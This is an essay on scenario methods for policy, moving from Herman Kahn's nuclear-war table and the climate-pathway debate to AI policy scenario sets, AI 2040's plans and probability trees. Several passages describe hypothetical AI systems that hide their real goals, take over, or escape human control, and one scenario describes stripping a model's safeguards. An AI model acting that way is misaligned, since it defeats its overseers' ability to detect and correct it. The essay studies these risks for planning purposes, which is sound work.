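In the late 1950s, many people believed that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity. The Hoover Institution notes that Nevil Shute's bestselling novel *On the Beach* and its film adaptation dramatised this idea. This belief left only two outcomes to consider, peace and extinction. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, thought this view hid enormous differences between possible nuclear wars. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table titled "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", which pairs numbers of American deaths with the time the economy might need to recover.

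| American deaths | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so the last row comes close to the popular picture. But someone who regarded every row as the end of the world would see no point in a policy that reduced deaths from 80 million to 20 million. The recovery times were rough guesses. Kahn admitted that numbers could make him look more certain than he was, but thought they were the only way to communicate even intuitive ideas accurately, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books. He also believed that the public in the early 1950s had found it hard to tell a war with 2 million deaths from one with 100 million.

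### Shelters and limited war

Kahn wanted the United States to build shelters, aim its weapons at Soviet airfields and missile sites instead of cities, and have forces that could fight a limited war. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), he distinguished deterring a direct attack on America from deterring lesser aggression, such as an attack on an ally. The threat of all-out war might prevent a direct attack, but few people would believe that a president would sacrifice American cities over a minor provocation.

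In a magazine extract from that work, Kahn imagined a new crisis over Berlin two or three years ahead. The Soviet Union gradually increases its pressure on the city, and the Americans, who think they have to choose between terrible violence and defeat, probably accept some face-saving way of losing it. Kahn thought they had other options, including a huge increase in military spending that would leave the Soviet Union worse off even if it won the city.

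The crisis came the following year. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for more conventional forces and for $207 million to find, mark and stock fallout shelters. Both requests were modest versions of what Kahn wanted. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, but the Western powers kept their part of the city without a war. This outcome fits Kahn's argument, although Soviet leaders may have held back simply because they feared nuclear war.

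### Whether planning to survive a war makes it more likely

James R. Newman, an editor of *Scientific American*, called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* recounts. Critics also objected on practical grounds that leaders who expect their country to survive a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. Shelters might also alarm an enemy, since a country planning a surprise attack would want them too. If so, it could be safer for everyone to keep believing that any nuclear war would be the end, even if that is an exaggeration.

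According to TIME's obituary of Kahn, *Thinker of the Unthinkable*, he claimed the opposite, that treating nuclear war as unthinkable made it more probable.

Expected deaths are the chance of war multiplied by the deaths if war comes. If shelters would cut deaths from 80 million to 40 million, they reduce expected deaths unless they at least double the chance of war, for example from 5 to 10 per cent. The critics can accept that middle outcomes exist and still be right, if preparing for those outcomes raises the risk of war enough to cancel the benefit. The historical evidence that it does is mixed.

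Some evidence suggests that leaders who thought in detail about limited nuclear war did not become relaxed about it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was closely identified with the strategists' fine distinctions. But according to Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power*, he privately decided during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that even one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable. Such a strike could be milder than the outcome in the first row of Kahn's table. Official studies had described far worse wars as something like victories. Burr (2023) describes one in which an American counterattack would kill 196 million people in the Soviet bloc within 30 days and "the balance of strength" would still favour the United States. American leaders did not start that war, and their confidence in such a result faded as Soviet forces grew.

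The worry about alarming an enemy has more support. In the early 1980s, some American officials and advisers argued that Soviet civil defence might keep Soviet deaths down to about 20 million. One of them, Richard Pipes, thought Soviet leaders would find that tolerable, according to The New York Review of Books. People with these views wanted more American weapons and shelters in response. Soviet preparations to survive a war had therefore helped persuade these Americans that the Soviet Union might start one. Kahn himself had warned in 1960 that America must not look too dangerous to its enemies, because the Soviet Union was most likely to strike if it expected to be struck first.

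A limited war might also escalate. Kahn accepted that threats and counterthreats can grow "almost without limit" unless something stops them. If most small nuclear wars became large ones, the outcomes in the upper rows of his table would rarely last, and planning for them would help little. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

The table also left out the worst outcomes. It counted only American deaths, and it predated the study of nuclear winter, which began in the 1980s. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. *Nuclear Famine* (2022), a report by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, cites an estimate by a Rutgers-led team that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would kill 5 billion of 6.7 billion people within two years, mostly through famine. Although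 Kahn listed seven outcomes where others had one, anyone who took his list as complete would have badly underestimated the danger.

The critics' argument is strongest against preparations that an enemy could mistake for plans to attack, and weaker against studying or describing middle outcomes. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for Congress, examined attacks of different sizes. It found that a nation might endure major attacks on its military targets, although as many as 20 million people could die, and that just ten missiles aimed at oil refineries could cause immense economic damage. *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982), one of the best-known warnings that nuclear war could end humanity, praised that study and others like it, so describing smaller wars evidently didn't make them look harmless.

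Kahn made a similar point in a 1961 letter about his book. He wrote that a textbook on cancer surgery doesn't make its readers indifferent to pain, even if the author never reminds them that the purpose is to save lives. The comparison is imperfect because a government that studies nuclear war might also start one, while surgeons don't cause the cancers they treat.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

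Climate researchers had more futures to consider than peace or annihilation, but much of their work came to focus on two. Around 2010 they settled on four standard pathways for atmospheric greenhouse gases, each named after the extra energy the gases would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre. The lowest was RCP2.6, which required drastic cuts in emissions, and the highest was RCP8.5.

A detailed climate model takes a lot of computing time, so modelling groups can run only a few scenarios. Researchers who study effects on crops or coastlines have good reasons to pick a high one and a low one, because a large difference is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. RCP8.5 was also the pathway whose designers had assumed no climate policy, so comparing it with a low pathway seemed to show what climate policy could achieve, and people began to call it "business as usual".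 But it was near the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy, and its designers had not presented it as the most likely of them. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that the label nevertheless spread widely in scientific and popular writing.

In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop treating the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that people would generally have to burn about five times as much coal by 2100 to reach it, which might be more than anyone could extract. Existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, compared with nearly 5°C in that scenario. They worried that exaggerating the likely warming could make people feel the problem was already out of control.

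How useful a policy looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. A policy that would hold warming to 2°C seems to prevent 3°C of warming if the alternative is 5°C, but only 1°C if the alternative is 3°C. Preventing 1°C could still be well worth the cost, but an official who had seen only the larger figure might feel misled on learning the smaller one.

### The defence of the high pathway

Schwalm and colleagues (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, replied that the pathway was still useful. It matched total historical emissions to within 1 per cent and was the closest of the four pathways to the emissions they expected by 2050 under current and stated policies. They also considered its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible.

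Total emissions matter because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, but they are a poor way to tell pathways apart early on. Suppose one world emits 40 billion tonnes every year, while another starts at 40 billion and increases its emissions by 1.5 per cent a year. After 30 years, the second world's total is only 25 per cent higher, although its annual emissions are 56 per cent higher. After 80 years, it emits more than three times as much each year. If total emissions match RCP8.5 up to 2050, that is therefore a reason to use RCP8.5 for a bridge that will last 30 years, but a weak reason to expect the climate RCP8.5 projects for 2100.

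Other scientists objected to how people were using the criticism. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, worried, much as Kahn's critics had, that admitting the worst is unlikely gives people an excuse to do less. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this would change much.

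Mann's worry is reasonable, but opponents of climate policy can also exploit an exaggerated baseline if they discover the exaggeration and use it to discredit the rest of the research. An author who wants to keep people alert to 5°C of warming can say that it is unlikely and would be terrible.

### Seven scenarios instead of a pair

The seven scenarios proposed for the next round of climate modelling no longer include anything as high as RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call emissions that high implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower.

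| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| High | Governments abandon climate policies, and emissions rise as far as seems plausible |
| High-to-Low | Much like High until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net zero CO₂ in 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero CO₂ in 2100 |
| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C |
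| Very Low | Rapid cuts bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after as small an overshoot as seems plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Cuts start later, so warming goes further past 1.5°C before returning to it by 2100 |

High and High-to-Low share their first decades and then separate, like a story with a branch point. Medium also has a branch, at an earlier date. A reader of all seven pathways can see that acting in 2040 is different from acting after 2050, and that neither is the last chance to act. A reader can't see this from only one high and one low pathway.

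The range of emissions scenarios has shrunk at both ends. The new Very Low scenario briefly exceeds 1.5°C because emissions have stayed too high to avoid it. The worst emissions pathway has been removed, but IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from an association of modelling teams, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. A middling emissions scenario can therefore still lead to extreme warming.

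Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium is not the most likely future. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, but give no probabilities, because calculating them would require judgments that researchers don't widely share. Omitting probabilities is honest but risky, because RCP8.5 had none either and many people came to treat it as the forecast.

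### Why a few detailed storylines cause overconfidence

Granger Morgan and David Keith had criticised this practice long before the argument about RCP8.5. Their 2008 paper, *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide*, discussed earlier climate scenarios, which came with detailed storylines about population, trade and technology. Drawing on psychological research, including work on the conjunction fallacy, they argued that a storyline's details also make it harder to think of other ways to reach the same result. Readers of a few detailed storylines will therefore tend to overestimate how much of the future those storylines cover.

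Morgan and Keith preferred to start from an outcome, such as a certain level of emissions in 2100, and look for many ways the world could get there. They also wanted analysts to give probabilities for ranges of outcomes. If experts refuse, people who have to build a dam or set a carbon tax must guess the probabilities themselves, usually with less knowledge.

The history of RCP8.5 supports the second part of this argument better than the first. Most users of the pathway worked with its numbers and didn't need to read a storyline, so vivid details can't explain why they took it for a forecast. The label and the lack of a stated probability are more likely causes. AI scenarios have vivid details as well.

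### What hundreds of scenarios can show

A scenario ensemble replaces a few stories with a large number of computed futures. In *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios* (2016), Céline Guivarch, Julie Rozenberg and Vanessa Schweizer analysed an ensemble of several hundred scenarios from a model of the world economy and its energy use. To make such an ensemble, researchers list uncertain assumptions, such as how fast productivity will grow or how much fossil fuel is left, choose a few possible values for each, and run the model with every combination. Five assumptions with three values each would give 3⁵, or 243, scenarios.

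The researchers then searched the results for groups of scenarios with similar outcomes but different causes. High emissions occurred with both fast and slow growth in income per person, and fast productivity growth didn't always lead to high emissions. A single high-emissions story would have included only one rate of income growth, and readers could easily have concluded that high emissions always come with that rate. The difference matters for policy because a rich country can afford sea walls and air conditioning that a poor one can't.

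Van Vuuren and colleagues found something similar when they designed their High scenario. A world of rapid economic growth and a world of hostile, inward-looking countries produced similar emissions. They chose the hostile world for High, partly because people there would find it harder to adapt. They used the fast-growing world for High-to-Low because it would have the technology and cooperation needed to cut emissions quickly later.

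The share of scenarios in an ensemble that reach an outcome depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to include, so it is not the probability of that outcome. Suppose emissions are high only when coal is cheap, and the researchers try one low coal price and two higher ones. A third of their scenarios have high emissions. If they add another low price, the share rises to half, although high emissions are no more likely than before. People's judgments in the experiments on partition dependence likewise depended on how the possibilities were divided.

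Collections of scenarios from many research teams have the same problem. For its 2022 report on reducing emissions, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) classified 1,202 scenarios by how much warming they would cause. In 700 of them, or 58 per cent, the world had a better than even chance of staying below 2°C. There were many such scenarios because governments had adopted targets like these and researchers wanted to know how to meet them, so 58 per cent is not the probability that the world will stay below 2°C. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch et al., 2022) discusses these biases and ways to handle them. To get a probability, someone still has to judge how likely the assumptions are. Even without probabilities, though, analysts can use a collection of scenarios to look for the conditions under which a policy fails.

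### What carries over to AI

The confusion about "business as usual" could easily happen with AI scenarios, and to some extent it seems to have happened already, since the *New York Times* headline presented *AI 2027* as a forecast. The baseline problem also applies. Comparing a pause in AI development with the race ending makes the pause look as valuable as possible. A fairer estimate would compare it with the full range of outcomes possible without a pause, including a plateau or a contained disaster.

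The argument of Kahn's critics also applies to some AI policies. A company with a good plan for containing a misbehaving system may release that system sooner, just as a government with shelters might take more risks. By the same arithmetic, a plan that halves the harm from each accident is worth having unless it more than doubles the number of accidents. One of the best reasons to worry about shelters is that a rival country could mistake them for preparations to attack. That worry mostly doesn't apply to a plan for shutting down a faulty AI, but it would apply if the plan involved one country racing to build a dominant AI for its own protection.

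Methods that depend on a good model are much harder to transfer to AI. Kahn could use data from weapons tests, and climate modellers can rely on well-established physics. Nobody has an equally reliable model of how a superintelligence would behave or how governments would respond to it. An ensemble of a thousand AI futures might therefore mostly reflect its modellers' beliefs about how the world works. It could still reveal surprising combinations of their assumptions, as ensembles have done for growth and emissions.

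Climate policy can also be gradual in a way that AI policy may not be. Every tenth of a degree makes some difference, and a government that does too little in one decade can do more in the next. If AI progress is slow enough for people to correct their mistakes, a series of scenarios that branch at different dates is a good model for AI policy. If the outcome is locked in within a brief period, AI policy is more like a nuclear crisis, in which leaders may have only days to decide and no chance to try again.

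## Scenario sets and branching trees made for AI policy

Several organisations have written sets of AI scenarios for policymakers, and most include more middle outcomes than *AI 2027*. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by how quickly AI improves and by whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build the most advanced systems.

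| Scenario | Main story | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits | Cheap, useful tools spread | Open models fuel a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Digital workers drive growth | Companies grow too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | An AI disaster leads to a slowdown | Careful, controlled progress | Competition starts again |
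| Arms Race | The US and China race each other | War over Taiwan | A long standoff |
| Take-off | AI rapidly improves itself | Humans lose control | Many developers have advanced AI |

The larger set therefore still includes a scenario with two endings. In the Plateau scenario, one ending is plainly better than the other, and a reader could remember them simply as the good ending and the bad one. But both are middle outcomes, so even that reader would have thought about two futures that *AI 2027* leaves out.

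The Plateau scenario also has a different kind of branch point, the result of a training run. In 2027 a leading company gambles on a run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. If the results are disappointing, AI stocks crash, but people gradually find good uses for the tools they have. If the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. Researchers strip out its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Because no committee can decide by vote whether a training run will work, readers of these two endings are more likely to think about preparing for both, while the vote in *AI 2027* encourages them to pick a side.

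CFG recommends stronger cybersecurity and institutions that can withstand shocks. It also warns that AI may concentrate power in the companies that control models, chips and data centres. Europe has few such companies, so CFG gives this danger more attention than it usually gets in American scenarios.

### How CFG chose its scenarios

The two questions that organise the scenarios simplify a longer process. CFG began with 25 factors that might shape AI's future and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

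Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations. For example, CFG ruled out every combination in which the United States and China are in an arms race but AI research is not automated, which removed 128 of the 512. It reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. But governments might start racing because they expect those gains, and could still be racing years later even if the gains never came.

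CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them plausible but less useful for planning. That choice is sensible for people preparing for trouble, but it could make open models look more dangerous to readers who don't know about the omission.

Outside experts improved the set by pointing out that an arms race might lead to a long standoff between rival powers. The team had assumed it would end in open conflict, and the standoff became the second ending. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts CFG consulted, so the set is not entirely independent of *AI 2027*.

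### The UK government's five scenarios

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, its second set of AI scenarios, in June 2026. The report rates each scenario from 1 to 5 on six scales: how capable AI is, how widely the best systems are distributed, how secure they are, how much people use them, how many workers they displace and how well countries cooperate.

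AI progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy AI displaces workers en masse and most of the profits go abroad. Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. Its AI systems hide their real goals and already control important infrastructure.

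Rating scenarios on several measures shows differences that sorting them only by how fast AI improves would miss. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest rating for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. Defenders generally keep up with attackers in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier many countries and companies have systems close to the best, which keeps prices low but also helps criminals.

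None of the five scenarios ends in extinction or a lasting utopia. Even Take-Off stops in 2030, when the AI systems could cause severe harm but have not yet done so. Four are clearly middle outcomes, though GO-Science can't say whether they would last. It adds a short outlook to 2040 for each, and warns that slow progress might leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

AI takes off in only one of the set's scenarios, and there it is badly controlled, so readers might conclude that very capable AI can't be secure. Six scales with five possible ratings each allow 15,625 (5⁶) combinations, so any small set leaves out nearly all of them. For the original 2023 set, GO-Science started with the 32 combinations of extreme values on five scales, cut them to 13, and had experts vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. A newer method, Polyscene (October 2026), also aims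 to choose scenarios that differ from one another. Choosing varied scenarios avoids near-duplicates, but it doesn't make the chosen scenarios likely.

Neither GO-Science nor CFG gives probabilities for its scenarios. CFG considered doing so but decided that readers should take each possibility seriously on its own. Readers might then give an AI takeoff a probability close to 20 per cent simply because it is one of five scenarios, an effect known as partition dependence.

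GO-Science also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can try their own policies in each future. It therefore doesn't recommend a policy, though it concludes that without government intervention, AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm.

Scenarios about slow progress have also aged quickly. In CFG's Plateau, AI progress stalls by late 2026. But GO-Science reports that the length of software tasks the best models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science's own later version puts the slowdown after 2028, and even its least capable AI writes nearly all code. "AI levels off" is therefore vague unless an author says when progress stalls and what AI can do by then.

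### Two hopeful scenarios

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways*, two hopeful scenarios that offer alternatives to a race towards general, autonomous AI. In the Tool AI pathway, people deliberately build powerful but specialised systems that stay under human control. The d/acc pathway spreads AI among many developers and focuses on technology that helps people defend themselves. Buterin, one of the critics of *AI 2027*, coined the name d/acc.

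Readers of this pair compare two ways of succeeding, so an oligarchy can't look good merely because the other ending is extinction. The pair could help a government decide, for instance, whether to limit the autonomy of AI systems or fund better defences. But two hopeful scenarios show little about how a policy might fail, and someone who read only these could underestimate the danger.

### From two endings to five plans

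*AI 2027* gave readers a frightening forecast but little advice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled this as a strong criticism in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and compared the slowdown ending to a desperate last throw in American football. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project answered that criticism with *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others. It recommends one policy, Plan A, and contrasts it with four alternatives.

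The story assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president chooses a plan. In Plan D, American companies race ahead at nearly full speed. In Plan C, they give up a few months of their lead over China to work on safety. In Plan B, the US government also sabotages China's AI programme, which gives the United States more time but could start a war. Plan S stops the development of more advanced AI altogether.

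Plan A is a deal with China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country's inspectors can enter the other's data centres, and companies publish nearly all their research, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses development once AI matches the top human experts, and vast numbers of these systems work on alignment.

The deal also has to be safe if it collapses. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times faster. If the world's computing power had grown a hundredfold by the time the deal collapsed, a takeoff that would once have taken a year might take about five weeks. Plan A therefore has each country build new data centres where its rival could destroy them, with China building in Canada, for example, and the United States in Mongolia.

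This plan is a slowdown only compared with the other plans. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, countries have to cap their economic growth at one doubling a year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Axios' *First look* (2026) nevertheless summed up the advice as "slow everything down", which could suggest a much calmer decade.

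*AI 2040* presents its branches as policies and estimates separately how well each might turn out, whereas the earlier *AI 2027* attached one outcome to each choice. It uses the two old endings to illustrate two of its five branches, sending readers who want to know what happens after Plan D to the race ending and those who choose Plan C to the slowdown ending.

### The authors' estimates

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, relays estimates from a supplement by Lifland. The first two columns of figures are Lifland's medians, assuming that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is. C+ is a stronger version of Plan C that uses domestic regulation to gain at least two months.

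| Plan | Avoids a misaligned takeover | Leads to a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deal with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: use up some of the lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland gave no figures for Plan S in this comparison and was not confident in the exact numbers for the other plans. By Lifland's estimate, the kind of plan that leads to the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* would produce a great future only about one time in five, and a takeover three times in five.

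The estimates also leave room for middle outcomes. Under Plan A, Lifland estimates a 72 per cent chance of no takeover but a 42 per cent chance of a great future. The 30-point gap must consist of futures in which humans avoid a takeover but things still go wrong, or at least not very well. Under Plan D the gap is 15 points.

These gaps can affect how the plans compare. Plan B (sabotage) is better than C+ (regulation) at avoiding a takeover, but the two are equally likely to lead to a great future. A reader who counted only takeovers would therefore prefer Plan B, while one who counted only great futures would be indifferent and might choose based on the risk of war. Plan A, the main recommendation, is best on both measures, so a two-outcome calculation still favors it.

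The authors think Plan A is unlikely, which makes it harder to decide whether to campaign for it. By Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of a great future by 3.2 points, while moving ten points from D to C+ would raise it by 1.5. Campaigning for C+ would therefore be better if it could shift a little more than twice as much probability as campaigning for Plan A. The authors have some sympathy with campaigning for C+. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regretted writing a story in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, since serious regulation at home might make a deal easier to reach.

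The authors' other estimates vary widely. 80,000 Hours reports that they give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, a little higher than the range in the table. Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent, while Lifland's figures imply a 28 per cent chance of a misaligned takeover. Both could be right if some takeovers leave people alive. The disagreement over Plan C is clearer, even though the co-authors agreed on every word of the scenario. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover at about 70 per cent and their co-author Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20.

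### What critics found missing

All five plans start from the same situation, with superintelligence a year or two away. Mowshowitz thought the loudest, and in some ways the best, objection to *AI 2040* was that superintelligence is not coming soon. Mowshowitz disagreed but accepted that anyone who believed this should oppose Plan A. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, similarly conceded in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that "none of this really matters" if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

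Kokotajlo defended the assumption by pointing to the record of people who predicted that AI was about to stall. They had named one barrier after another, such as common sense or working independently, and AI had usually overcome each within a couple of years. He told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible remaining barrier was that AI needs far more examples than a person does. Even this might not slow AI research much, because companies can record thousands of researchers at work and easily check whether their experiments succeed.

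This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a plateau, but a weaker reason to leave one out of a comparison of policies. If AI progress stalled in 2029, governments following Plan A would have tracked the world's chips and made companies publish their research when there was no intelligence explosion to prevent. Some of that might be worth doing anyway, since publishing research would help smaller companies compete. A branch in which progress stalls would have let readers see which parts of the plan they would regret. CFG and GO-Science both wrote about a future in which progress stalls, but neither did so to test Plan A.

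Critics also found policies missing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, since this might be popular and has legal precedents. Plan B does merge the main laboratories into one project under the president, but it does so to compete with China. The commenter was imagining a takeover driven by domestic politics, which could happen with or without a deal. Kokotajlo himself named another missing option, in which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China follows.

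Richard Ngo, who was a paid adviser on the scenario, thought its form was confusing. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt Plan A and also predicts what would happen if they did. Readers can't easily tell which events the authors want, which they expect, and which they dislike but included to be realistic. For example, Ngo would have preferred humans to hand over control to AI much more slowly, and according to Mowshowitz, so would the authors. The date in the title adds to the confusion, because people who read only the title may think the authors want AI in charge by 2040.

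### Five worlds from three questions

A scenario tree can cover more futures than a set of stories because each branch needs only a question and a short description. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak drew an early one for AI in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). They first asked whether AI progress would fizzle out. If not, they asked whether civilisation would continue in a recognisable form, and then whether the result would be good or bad.

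This produces five worlds. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. Civilisation remains recognisable in both Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but in Futurama AI is used to make people better off, while AI-Dystopia has much more surveillance and inequality. In Singularia, superintelligent AI creates something like a paradise, and in Paperclipalypse it destroys humanity. A story with two endings might include only Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

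Aaronson and Barak did not say how likely each world was, and the order of the questions could mislead a reader who tried to estimate it. Someone with no idea might answer 50 per cent to each question, which gives AI-Fizzle a 50 per cent chance and each of the other four worlds 12.5 per cent. If the tree instead began by asking whether civilisation would continue recognisably, and asked about a fizzle only if the answer was yes, the same person would give Paperclipalypse, the worst world, a 25 per cent chance, double the earlier figure, even though the five worlds had not changed.

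### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne used a tree to estimate the chance of catastrophe in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They started with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways.

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
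2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. If each has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Two people could therefore both think that no single safeguard is likely to work, yet one could put the chance of destruction about ten times higher than the other.

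The calculation is correct only if each chance is conditional on the earlier events not having happened. The chance of a ban, for instance, must be estimated for a world where science has not stopped AI progress. Frightening accidents in that world might make a ban more likely, while companies earning trillions of dollars from AI might make it less likely.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and destruction happens only if all four safeguards fail. Each safeguard has an 80 per cent chance of working in a careful world and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. The risk of destruction is then half of 0.2⁴ plus half of 0.8⁴, or about 21 per cent. Treating the safeguards as independent, each with its average 50 per cent chance of working, would give a risk of only 6 per cent.

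The risk is higher because each failure is evidence that the world is careless. The chance that the next safeguard works falls from 50 per cent to 32 per cent after one failure, 24 per cent after two and 21 per cent after three. Few people would think to make these adjustments if someone just asked them how likely alignment was to succeed.

The four stories also suggest different policies. Someone who relies on a ban has reason to campaign for something like Plan S, while someone who relies on detection should want better ways to monitor and shut down AI systems. But every route through Cappelen and colleagues' tree ends in one of only two kinds of outcome, so the tree would need further branches after survival to help people choose between policies that affect who holds power.

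### How long chains mislead

Adding steps to a tree can change the answer even when every step looks reasonable. With ten ways to survive instead of four, each with a 10 per cent chance, the risk of destruction falls from 66 to 35 per cent. If the six extra ways are real, the new estimate is better. But an optimist could also reach ten by splitting one way into several without lowering the probability of each.

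Chains that lead *to* catastrophe have the opposite effect. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each conditional on the steps before it. Their product is about 5 per cent. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would bring it to 12 per cent, although none of these changes seems large. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

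A person who says 50 per cent whenever a question seems hard would get very different results from these methods. Asked directly whether AI will destroy humanity, this person would say 50 per cent. The tree with four ways to survive would give 6 per cent, and a chain of six steps to disaster would give less than 2 per cent. Anyone who uses such a tree should therefore also estimate the final outcome directly, and re-examine at least one of the two answers if they are far apart.

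Yes-or-no questions also hide differences of degree and timing. People might detect and disable dangerous systems for forty years and then fail once. That future doesn't fit well in a tree that branches only on whether detection "works", even though those forty years would give people time to find something better. Similarly, CFG counts AI as having automated research if it can make research three times faster, so a world where AI makes it 2.9 times faster is grouped with worlds where AI hardly helps.

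### Trees that help people change their minds

A tree can be useful even if it doesn't produce a believable overall estimate. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tested *conditional trees*, in which experts name earlier events that would change their estimate of a later one. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions about events that would greatly change their views on AI risk.

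Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They also see a 20 per cent chance of a particular kind of AI accident by 2030. If the accident happens, their extinction estimate would rise to 30 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate would fall to 5 per cent. The weighted average is still 10 per cent, as it should be, but the accident question is worth watching because either answer would change their estimate. A question about whether a company will release its next model in March or April may attract many more forecasters and still be nearly useless for estimating extinction risk.

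Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their own views of extinction risk. On average, the experts' questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The group was small, and its members were predicting how they would react to hypothetical news. They considered only extinction, though the same method would work for a dictatorship or a long plateau.

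Policymakers could use such questions to look for early signs of which branch they are on. A reader of CFG's Plateau scenario, for example, might watch for a very large training run with disappointing results, or for a downloadable model whose safeguards outsiders had removed.

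## Testing policies against many futures

A government can choose a policy without knowing which branch it is on by looking for a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably across many futures even if it is the best in few of them. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method of searching for such policies. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

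### Looking for the ways a policy fails

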